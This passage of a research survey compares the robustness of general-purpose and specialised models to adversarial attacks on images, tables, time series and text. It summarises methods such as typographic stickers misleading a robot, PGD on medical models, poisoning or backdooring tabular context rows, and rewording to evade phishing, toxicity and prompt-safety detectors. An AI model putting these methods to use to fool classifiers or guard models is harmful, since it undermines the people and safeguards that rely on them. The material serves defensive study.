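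The repair has another drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure, which is that a model that ignores writing can't read a street sign or a medicine label. Hufe and colleagues recommend their repaired models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading text. The repair makes a model slightly more specialised, because it removes an ability that the job doesn't need.

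### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

A wrong label can have physical consequences. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied a robot in a simulated home that finds a named object, picks it up and carries it to another place. They put stickers bearing the object's name closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself.

Iranmanesh and Liu say written words don't fool the detector that the robot's original software used to identify objects. They added CLIP to make the final identification, as some other robot systems do. Their study therefore shows that the robot became vulnerable when they added a more general component, not that the original robot was vulnerable.

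Even without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 test tasks. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu ran the attack on these 59 tasks so that they could attribute any new mistake to the sticker. In 40 of them, the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker itself but in three cases a knife in front of it.

The robot stored CLIP's answer on a map of the home and didn't check it again before grasping, so one misidentification could make the whole task fail. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped, because a sticker bearing the right object's name got a matching score in the same range as the object itself, between 0.28 and 0.30. Other objects scored at most 0.25.

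### Medical scans

Misleading notes give the specialised model a clear win, but tests on medical images point the other way for ordinary fine-tuning. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of preparing a model to answer questions about X-rays, MRI scans and six other kinds of medical image. Their own method, *SafeMed-R1*, uses adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training on images that an attack has altered. They tested the models on clean images and under PGD:

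| Model | Preparation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General-purpose, zero-shot | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General-purpose, zero-shot | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Medical, zero-shot | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning, with written reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Adversarial fine-tuning | 92.8% | 82.3% |
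| Qwen3-VL-4B | Adversarial fine-tuning, with written reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The rows for Qwen3-VL-4B are the most informative because the models in them start from the same family of small general-purpose models. Ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by about 17 points but left the model more than 30 points worse under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by about 3 points less and produced the most robust models in the table. Ordinary fine-tuning may have taught the model fragile shortcuts like those Kumano analysed, but Pramana and colleagues didn't test for this.

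The comparison with the zero-shot models is less reliable. Their scores for each kind of scan are all whole percentages, which suggests they were tested on far fewer questions than the 17,662 in the full test set. PGD was also the only attack tested, and the *SafeMed-R1* models had trained against it. A different attack might do more damage to the *SafeMed-R1* models, or to the zero-shot models if their gradients were less useful to PGD. The collapse after ordinary fine-tuning is a more reliable result, because a stronger attack could only lower the 25% score.

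MedGemma, which had medical training but no fine-tuning for this test, fell by about 14 points and finished among the general-purpose models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent advantage for medical models. They used substitute models to alter 1,000 medical images, then tried the images on six other models. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading diagnoses and smaller changes to the image. Their strongest attack scored 0.67 and 0.63 on two open general-purpose models, and 0.57 and 0.34 on two medical ones. But it scored 0.41 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, between its scores on the two medical models. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack made the weaker of the two medical models choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time.

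Ghosh and colleagues attribute the better results to reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and the more resistant medical model both write out intermediate steps before answering. Pramana and colleagues found that reasoning added 2 points under attack after adversarial fine-tuning and subtracted 1 point after ordinary fine-tuning. Neither study isolates reasoning from other differences between models, but both suggest that a medical label is a poor predictor of a model's resistance to attack.

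### Why a general model is harder to harden

Adversarial training worked well for a model with one job, but a developer who uses it on a general-purpose model also has to preserve all the model's other abilities. In *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review of eight papers on CLIP and similar models, Xu and Sun (2025) report that standard adversarial training on ImageNet makes CLIP more robust on ImageNet but sharply reduces its accuracy on 15 other collections of images.

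The damage occurs because CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with text embeddings. Standard adversarial training uses only the number of the correct class, so it moves the image embeddings to wherever they best separate ImageNet's classes under attack, while the text embeddings stay where they were. A satellite photograph of a forest may then land far from the phrase "a satellite photo of a forest", even though the training involved neither. A supervised classifier avoids this problem because it learns its class weights together with its image features and only has to recognise the classes it was trained on.

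An early remedy called TeCoA keeps the phrases in the training by teaching CLIP to place the embedding of an attacked image closer to the phrase for the correct class than to the phrases for other classes. This preserves more of CLIP's accuracy on new image collections than standard adversarial training does. But according to Xu and Sun, models trained this way still lose a notable amount of accuracy on unaltered images and resist larger changes poorly.

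Later methods keep the model closer to its original state. PMG-AFT keeps an untouched copy of CLIP and penalises the hardened model when its answers on attacked images differ from the copy's. TGA-ZSR penalises differences in which parts of the image the two models rely on.

A method called LAAT starts from a different diagnosis, which is that CLIP's phrases for different classes lie too close together. Suppose two phrases have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of c between them, and that an image's embedding coincides with the correct phrase. The shortest shift that makes the other phrase match equally well has length

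√((1 − c)/2)

This is 0.32 when c = 0.8 and 0.63 when c = 0.2, so an attacker has to move the embedding twice as far in the second case. LAAT therefore spreads the phrases apart before adversarial training. This can distort their meanings, since "wolf" should stay closer to "dog" than to "teapot", and a later method called TIMA adds a penalty to limit the distortion.

Other defences don't change CLIP's weights, so they can't damage what it has learned. CLIPure, for example, moves the embedding of a suspect image towards the region where embeddings of clean images usually lie, which takes extra computation for each image. Defences of this kind need testing against adaptive attacks.

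Xu and Sun also propose large-scale adversarial pretraining. A model trained this way would learn robustness and how to match images with text at the same time, so the hardening would not disrupt matching it had already learned.

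## How do they compare on tables and time series?

General-purpose models also exist for tables, such as a bank's loan records, and for time series, such as hourly electricity use. Most of them process numbers rather than words, so misleading notes and hidden instructions don't affect them. But the models for tables, unlike models trained for one task, read examples of the task every time they make a prediction, so an attacker could change their predictions by tampering with those examples.

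### Learning from rows in the input

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It could train a model on past loans, commonly XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It could also use TabPFN or TabICL without training them on its loans, because their developers pretrained them on many synthetic tables, which taught them to infer labels from labelled examples. The bank gives the model a table of past loans and their outcomes, called the context, along with the new application. The model then predicts the outcome in a single pass, without any change to its weights.

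Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, investigated how these models turn a context into a prediction. TabPFN acts much like a weighted vote. At a late layer, it gives each context row j a weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of class c is then roughly

P(c) ≈ Σ aⱼ over the rows j labelled c

A few rows usually get most of the weight. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always guessing the most common class. TabICL acts more as if it averages its internal representations of the rows in each class, then picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. That rule alone came within about one percentage point of TabICL's accuracy.

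Editing the table of past loans does not affect a trained XGBoost model until someone retrains it. TabPFN and TabICL read the table at each prediction, so anyone who can edit it can change the next answer. An attacker can therefore target either the table or the row that the model is classifying.

### Altering the row to be classified

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, altered only the new row, not the context. They compared TabPFNv2 and TabICL with seven specialised models, of which five were neural networks and two were built from decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest). The three datasets covered credit applications, phishing URLs and the survival of intensive-care patients.

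The attacker knew the model's weights and its context, but had to obey each dataset's rules, such as that a salary can't be negative. One attack, CAPGD, follows the gradient as PGD does and repairs any broken rules after each step. Another, MOEVA, evolves altered rows over many generations without using gradients, and keeps those that best combine a wrong answer, a small change and valid values. The strongest attack, CAA, runs CAPGD and then MOEVA.

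Djilani and colleagues measured accuracy only on rows from the positive class, with these results before and after CAA:

| Model | Credit, clean | Credit, attacked | URLs, clean | URLs, attacked | Intensive care, clean | Intensive care, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
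| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 2.8% | 92.5% | 47.1% | 72.3% | 50.3% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 93.6% | 8.3% | 75.5% | 46.0% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 10.6% | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 9.1% | 79.7% | 5.5% |

STG, a neural network that learns which columns to ignore, was the most robust model on every dataset, beating both general-purpose models by more than 30 points each time. But four of the seven specialised models did worse than both general-purpose models on credit data, as did four on URLs and only two on intensive-care data. Djilani and colleagues say in one place that the general-purpose models are as vulnerable as the others and sometimes more so, and in another that they are significantly more vulnerable. The table supports the milder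 claim. A developer would have gained a lot of robustness by testing several specialised models and choosing STG, but little or none by choosing XGBoost for its accuracy on clean data.

The general-purpose models also had less data. Their context could hold at most 10,000 rows, whereas the credit dataset has over a million. The specialised models came from an earlier benchmark, where they had been tuned over 100 rounds.

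Some of the scores reflect weak attacks rather than robust models. On URLs, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD, the highest score of any model tested, but only 20.2% once the attack included MOEVA. The random forest's score on credit data fell from 27.5% to 6.5% when the attacker instead used rows designed to fool VIME.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, found even less difference between the two kinds of model. They attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two datasets for detecting intrusions in network traffic. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model, attacked the imitation and tried the altered rows on the original. The altered rows changed the model's answer more often than random noise of the same size did. When the attack was most effective, the difference was 38 percentage points on TabPFN, 35 on TabICL and 39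 on XGBoost for the first dataset, and 54, 51 and 52 for the second. The attack could change every column freely, though, so some of the altered rows may describe traffic that no real attacker could send.

### Borrowing a general-purpose model to attack others

An attacker who can't see inside a bank's model can easily use TabPFN or TabICL as a substitute for it, because they need only a modest set of labelled rows and no training. On intensive-care data, rows that Djilani and colleagues designed to fool TabICL lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%. Rows designed to fool a random forest lowered it only to 72.3%, even though a random forest is much more like XGBoost than TabICL is.

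General-purpose models weren't always the best substitutes. On credit data, rows designed to fool VIME cut XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, while rows designed to fool TabPFN, a general-purpose model, cut it to 32.7%. The main advantage of a general-purpose substitute is that it takes less work to set up.

An attacker can also download the same TabPFN weights that the bank uses, so the bank can keep only its context secret. Djilani and colleagues tested how much this secrecy helps. On credit data, TabPFN kept 9.2% accuracy against an attacker with the exact context, 32.6% against one with other rows from the same source, and 46.0% against one with a tenth of the context. On intensive-care data, accuracy was 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9% respectively, so secrecy helped much less.

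### Hardening the context

Defenders can also change the context. Djilani and colleagues' defence, adversarial in-context learning, does this without changing the model's weights. It splits the context into parts, attacks the rows in one part while using the others as context, and puts the altered rows back with their correct labels. It then repeats this with the next part, for up to 20 rounds. The final context contains examples of the kinds of change an attacker might make.

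On credit data, this defence raised TabPFN's accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% and TabICL's from 10.2% to 39.6%. TabPFN also rose from 25.2% to 69.4% on URLs and from 30.8% to 51.5% on intensive-care data. Clean accuracy on the positive class changed by less than a percentage point in each case. Adversarial fine-tuning of the weights helped much less, raising TabPFN's accuracy on credit data to only 12.0%. The new defence also needed a strong attack to alter the rows. With CAPGD alone, TabPFN reached only 14.7%.

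After adversarial training, the best specialised models were well ahead of the hardened general-purpose models. Under attack, TabTransformer reached 69.9% accuracy on credit data, STG 89.8% on URLs and RLN 66.6% on intensive-care data. But the training failed badly in other cases. On credit data, STG scored only 13.4%, mainly because its clean accuracy had dropped to 16.7%, and TabNet scored zero with or without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives STG's hardened score on credit data as 81.5%, which contradicts its results table.) The hardened general-purpose models had no such failures, so they may suit a developer who can't test many alternatives.

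### Damaging the context as a whole

One result from Biloš and colleagues seems to favour the general-purpose models. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN had higher average accuracy than XGBoost on clean data, where it led by 2.6 points, and under all eight disturbances they tested. Under the disturbance where the models did worst, the lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

Most of these disturbances damage the context, whereas CAA alters one new row until the answer changes. Some flip the labels of particular context rows or add noisy rows, and others stretch or squash the values in each column. Biloš and colleagues retrained XGBoost and an ordinary neural network on the damaged data, so every model faced the same problem.

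Since TabPFN started ahead, the drop from each model's clean score is more informative. These are the drops in percentage points on 24 of the datasets:

| Disturbance | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noisy rows | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Flipping labels in dense regions | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Adding a mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
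| Flipping labels near the boundary between classes | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Taking cube roots | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Applying a soft exponential | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Replacing values with their ranks | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Burying the signal in directions with little variation | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

The average drop is 3.4 points for TabPFN, 2.9 for TabICL, 3.7 for XGBoost and 4.1 for the neural network. By this measure, the general-purpose models are about as resilient as the specialised ones, and their lead over XGBoost comes mostly from higher accuracy before the data is disturbed. TabPFN and TabICL are particularly vulnerable to having values replaced with ranks. This keeps the order of the values but erases the distances between them, and both models depend on how similar rows are. Their accuracy fell about twice as much as the neural network's.

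### Adding one false row

Average accuracy can hide an attack on a single prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) considered an attacker who knows which row the model will classify and can edit the table that supplies the context. The attacker could be a loan applicant with access to the bank's records. The attacker overwrites one context row with an exact copy of the target row and gives the copy the wrong label.

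Across 30 datasets, with at most 2,400 rows in each context, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the false label caused the errors. The models' performance on other rows barely changed, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

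When one false copy reversed TabPFN's prediction, that copy received 31% of the weight on average. The genuine rows of the wrong class also rose from 11% of the weight to 45%, which brought the total for that class to 76%. In TabICL, the class averages hardly moved, but the model's internal representation of the target row shifted towards the wrong class. This may explain why a mislabelled row at the centre of a class had so little effect in Biloš and colleagues' tests. It was close to an average member of the class but not to any particular row that the model had to classify.

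Specialised models were vulnerable to the same attack. After training on the same tables with one false row, a random forest got 98.7% of the targeted predictions wrong and CatBoost, which resembles XGBoost, got 52% wrong. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, got only 1.8% wrong, but it was the least accurate model on clean data. General-purpose models are therefore not unusual in being vulnerable to false data, but a false row affects them immediately, before the bank retrains anything, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Alparslan recommends controlling who can edit the context, recording which rows each prediction used and checking the context before each prediction. A search for duplicates would catch an exact copy.

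Nassiri and colleagues asked what an attacker could do without falsifying anything. Their attacker could only influence which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and favoured those that looked most like the opposite class. For each row i, they calculated the distance to the nearest row with a different label,

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over the rows j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ

and chose the rows with the smallest distances. Filling up to 20% of the context this way caused no consistent harm. On the first traffic dataset, TabPFN's accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% and TabICL's from 99.8% to 99.7%. Accuracy on the hardest tenth of the test rows didn't steadily fall either. Both tasks were very easy for these models, however, and other ways of choosing rows might do more damage.

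Planting a backdoor worked far better. A backdoor is a pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. Nassiri and colleagues put an extreme value in selected columns of 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows as harmless. Malicious traffic with the same extreme value then passed as harmless 96% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed high. XGBoost was unaffected, but only because they trained it on clean data. They cite earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

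### Pushing forecasts off course

Zhang and colleagues attacked six general-purpose forecasting models on eight datasets, including electricity use, traffic, weather and sales. In the main tests, each model received 128 past values. The attacker could alter between a quarter and all of them, within a limit that depended on how much the series varied. They used two attacks, PGD and a black-box method called SimBA, which tries small changes in turn and keeps those that move the forecast further from the original.

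Zhang and colleagues' relative measure of the damage is

relative increase in error = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

A value of 1 means that the attack doubled the error. Averaging their results over the eight datasets gives the following:

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 1.35 |
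| Chronos | not applicable | 0.43 |

General-purpose models can evidently differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by about 34, but UniTS's by only about 1.5. The two models had similar clean errors on most of the datasets, so clean error doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues credit UniTS's pretraining on several tasks at once, but Ghamizi and colleagues' image experiments cast doubt on how generally that explanation applies. Among other differences, UniTS predicts all the future values together, whereas TimesFM predicts them in sequence, so an early mistake may affect the later ones.

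TimeMoE looks the most robust under PGD, probably because of gradient masking. It did worse under SimBA than under PGD on all eight datasets, which is a sign of masking. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its internal networks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient. UniTS shows no such sign, since PGD did more damage than SimBA on every dataset. Chronos and TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of TabPFN, convert values into discrete categories, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical.

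Giving a model more history improved its forecasts on unaltered data. But when PGD could change half of the input, extending the history from 128 values to 512 increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. That also let the attacker alter 256 values instead of 64, so the experiment doesn't show that long histories are more fragile when the attacker can alter only a fixed number of values. Forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the most recent values. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, except that the 200-million-parameter TimesFM did worse than the 500-million-parameter version. Size made no consistent difference under SimBA.

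All six models are general-purpose, so this study can't show whether a specialised forecaster would be safer. Such forecasters are a realistic alternative. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues trained SAMFormer, a model with fewer than 50,000 parameters, from scratch to predict one household's daily electricity use. Its average error was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for a fine-tuned TimesFM with 500 million parameters. The researchers didn't attack either model.

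An older comparison does include specialised models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, tested iTransformer and TimesNet, both trained for each dataset, alongside three kinds of broader model. TimeGPT is a general-purpose forecaster. LLMTime writes the series out as text and asks a language model to continue it. Time-LLM adapts a language model using a tenth of the data for each dataset. The attack was black-box and changed each value by an amount equal to 2% of the dataset's mean. It estimated a harmful direction from the model's responses and tried to make the forecast resemble random noise. The increases in average error were:

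| Dataset | LLMTime with GPT-4 | TimeGPT | Time-LLM with GPT-2 | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature 1 | 15% | 3% | 23% | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer temperature 2 | 22% | 5% | 22% | 4% | 2% |
| Istanbul traffic | 56% | 1% | 31% | 4% | 2% |
| Weather | 27% | 65% | 53% | 23% | 7% |
| Exchange rates | 31% | 51% | 36% | 18% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the broader models are generally less robust. That holds for LLMTime on every dataset, and adapting a language model to the task didn't protect Time-LLM. TimeGPT was about as robust as the specialised models on the first three datasets and much less robust on the other two, although its error on the weather data was still small in absolute terms.

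The attack was also weak, and a stronger one can do far more damage, as PGD did to TimesFM. None of these studies ran a white-box attack on a general-purpose forecaster and a specialised one under the same conditions, so the advantage of specialised forecasters is unproven against an attacker who knows the model.

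## How do they compare at classifying manipulated text?

Spam filters, phishing detectors and moderation tools sort text into a fixed set of labels. A developer can fine-tune a model to do this or prompt a general-purpose language model for the label. In both cases, an attacker tries to reword a message so that it gets the wrong label but still has the intended effect on readers. Readers can see any change to a word, unlike a tiny change to an image, so the attacker has to search for substitutes that keep the meaning.

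### Swapping words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a search method called TextFooler. It first deletes each word of a text in turn to see how much the classifier relies on it. If F(X) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label for text X, the importance of word wᵢ is

I(wᵢ) = F(X) − F(X without wᵢ)

TextFooler scores each word's importance by how much deleting it changes the classifier's output, with an extra term if the deletion alone changes the label. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech and leave the text's meaning about the same, as measured by a separate model. It stops when the label changes.

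TextFooler attacks classifiers by replacing words in the text. The strongest classifier it was tested on was BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune to output labels. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews, from 97.0% to 6.6% on business reviews and from 97.8% to 19.3% on fake news. It replaced between 6% and 22% of the words across five tasks. Two older kinds of network did slightly worse, and both scored below 1% on the film reviews, so BERT's broad pretraining gave it only a little protection.

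These results are old, and the attacker had unusual freedom. TextFooler needed the classifier's confidence scores and sent BERT an average of 1,134 queries for each film review. A social network would probably block anyone who sent that many. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) therefore allowed only 50 attempts per text. Their attack uses a language model to reword the text, splits the rewordings into small changes and combines the most promising ones. Within the 50-attempt limit, it beat earlier methods, especially on long news articles.

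A classifier may be right to change its label if the altered words change what the text says. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) reports a manual review of 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts from one attack. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

### Attacks made for BERT

Early tests of chat models reused texts from the AdvGLUE collection. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced the collection, which was made by running 14 attacks on standard language tasks and having crowd workers check the results. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) reports attack success rates between 18% and 55% for zero-shot ChatGPT on AdvGLUE and a second collection. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE.

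AdvGLUE can't show which kind of model is more robust, because its attacks use words chosen to fool fine-tuned BERT and similar models. Some of these attacks also work on general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but those models still have an advantage because the attacks weren't made for them. A fair comparison would use either new attacks made for each model or rewordings not tuned to any of them.

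### Phishing and spam

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, took the second approach. They had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails to sound calmer and more professional, without using any detector's answers to guide it. They then gave the same emails to commercial mail filters, three trained classifiers and five prompted language models, one of which was GPT-4o itself. Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, restate some of the results as original accuracies and later drops, which give these figures:

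| Detector | Original emails | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 98.5% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Naive Bayes, trained | 97.2% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, trained | 96.8% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

GPT-4's lead over the trained classifiers was less than 2 points on the original emails and between about 4 and 6 points on the hardest ones. But both trained classifiers in the table work by weighing individual words, so they perform much worse when words like "urgent" disappear. The experiment didn't include a fine-tuned language model, which might have done much better.

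The result also does not extend to every general-purpose model. Thapa and colleagues prompted small, compressed models that can run on one computer. The best model classified 81% of ordinary emails correctly, and the worst classified 49% correctly, about the same as random guessing.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 2,000 unaltered emails and 189 reworded phishing emails. GPT-4o classified 95% of the unaltered emails correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. Rewording got 4.2% of the phishing emails past GPT-4o, 12.7% past Claude and none past Grok.

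These rewordings weren't tuned to the models either, and tuning can make attacks much more successful. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on prompted versions of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older method based on fixed rewriting instructions succeeded at most about 1% of the time. The paper's own attacks used a language model to revise each text for up to eight rounds, based on whether the last version had fooled the target. They succeeded 25% to 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 60% to 100% on Llama. The low success rates for untuned rewording are therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do, as Nasr and colleagues also found with defences for language models.

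Sultana and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the texts they had altered to fool general-purpose models, the reverse of what was done with AdvGLUE. A specialised BERT classifier, trained on toxic comments, caught all of the original texts but missed 68% of the versions tuned to GPT-4o and 91% of those tuned to Llama.

However, some of these successes are doubtful. The rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often milder than the originals, so "not toxic" may sometimes have been the right answer. Many of the spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers, which a real spammer would have to put back.

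### Detectors that raise too many alarms

A detector that labels every email as phishing would miss no reworded phishing emails, and Hasan and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. Grok missed none of the reworded emails, but in a separate test it wrongly flagged 24.1% of legitimate English emails, the highest rate. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10.0%. Claude, which missed the most reworded emails, had the lowest rate at 2.4%.

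The same problem affects a test in *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection Using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025). Altered comments reversed more than half of Llama 2's correct answers but had little effect on CodeLlama, a related model for writing code. However, CodeLlama also tended to label comments as hate speech whether or not they were, which makes it hard to push towards "not hate speech".

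A detector that flags too many legitimate messages can be useless even without an attack. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 98.4% of spam text messages but also flagged 52.6% of legitimate ones. GPT-4 caught only 85.7% of the spam but flagged just 0.2% of legitimate messages. A comparison of prompted and trained detectors therefore needs to include both the share of spam caught and the share of legitimate messages flagged, with and without the attack.

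### Hate speech in disguise

*MMBERT* (2025) describes a specialised model that detected disguised Chinese hate speech better than both fine-tuned text classifiers and prompted language models, even when the prompts included examples of disguised posts. Its largest lead over the best fine-tuned classifier came on the disguised posts, where it scored 8.4 points higher on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model was built to withstand such disguises, so the result shows what a specialised model can do with suitable training and may not hold for ordinary ones.

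Without such preparation, specialised toxicity classifiers can fall to nearly zero accuracy on slightly altered text (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*). Furniturewala and Zubiaga traced much of the weakness to individual attention heads, as Hufe and colleagues did for misleading words in pictures. Switching off a single head restored up to 70 points of accuracy under attack in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It restored 37 points in Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to flag unsafe text. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 0.6 points.

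### Do larger models resist rewording?

General-purpose models are usually much larger than specialised classifiers, so size might explain part of any difference between them. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this with white-box attacks on three families of open models, called T5, OPT and Llama. Their attack used gradients to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. These are some of the results for film reviews, in full and as short extracts:

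| Model | Parameters | Full reviews, clean | Full reviews, attacked | Extracts, clean | Extracts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.8% | 12.6% | 90.8% | 24.2% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 91.2% | 31.0% | 96.6% | 22.5% |
| OPT | 125 million | 86.2% | 66.4% | 88.1% | 74.1% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 96.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 94.8% | 82.0% | 96.8% | 82.0% |
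| Llama | 13 billion | 94.7% | 82.4% | 96.3% | 81.2% |

Larger OPT models held up better, but model family mattered far more than size. The smallest OPT model kept more than twice as much accuracy on full reviews as a T5 model almost 90 times its size. But the attack may not have been equally strong against each family. On full reviews, it replaced 7% to 14% of the words for T5 and 3% to 7% for OPT. The attack also relied on gradients, so gradient masking could have made some models look more robust than they are.

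Yang and colleagues fine-tuned every model, so their results don't show how a prompted model would compare. Fine-tuning methods also differ, and developers often adapt large models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This uses fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how a second round of fine-tuning affects robustness, but they also attacked models after a single round. Averaged over three tasks and two attacks, the success rate ranged from 41% to 49% across seven smaller models with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 49% to 56% across three larger models with LoRA.

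*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* found a similar pattern. Fine-tuned BERT resisted attacks better than two much larger Gemma models on three of four misinformation tasks, although the Gemma models were usually more accurate on unaltered text. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model than against BERT. An attack scores higher if it changes the label while keeping the text close to the original. The larger models were again the only ones trained with a version of LoRA, so neither study can separate the effect of size from that of the training method. Both still show that a larger classifier isn't necessarily harder to fool.

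### Detectors of malicious prompts

Many companies put a detector in front of a chatbot to catch harmful requests and hidden instructions. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) concluded that small specialised models often beat larger general-purpose ones at this task. They asked ten models whether each of 100 malicious prompts was safe. Llama Guard 3 1B, a specialised detector with a billion parameters, flagged 76%, while a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters flagged 54%.

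The other scores don't fit that conclusion. A general-purpose model with a billion parameters flagged 73%, three prompts fewer than the top scorer. The four larger Llama Guard models flagged between 7% and 33%, so most of the specialists did worse than all three of the best general-purpose models. Two base models scored zero, but base models continue text and may not have answered the question. The scoring counted any reply without the word "unsafe" as a missed threat.

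There were also no harmless prompts in the test, so a program that always printed "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The test measures how readily a model flags suspicious text, not how well it resists an attacker who is trying to get past it. If the attack success rate counts only texts that the detector caught at first, the two are related by

detection under attack = detection before attack × (1 − attack success rate)

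Shahin and Alsmadi's prompts were already disguised, so we can't tell from their single score how many prompts a detector misses because of the rewording. A detector that catches 80% of malicious prompts but misses 5% of those once they are reworded ends up at 76%, and so does one that catches 95% and then misses 20% of those.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, ran a much better test, with 33 detectors, harmless texts and a separate score for each job. These are some of the leading systems:

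| Job | Detector | Kind | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Openly harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Disguised harmful requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
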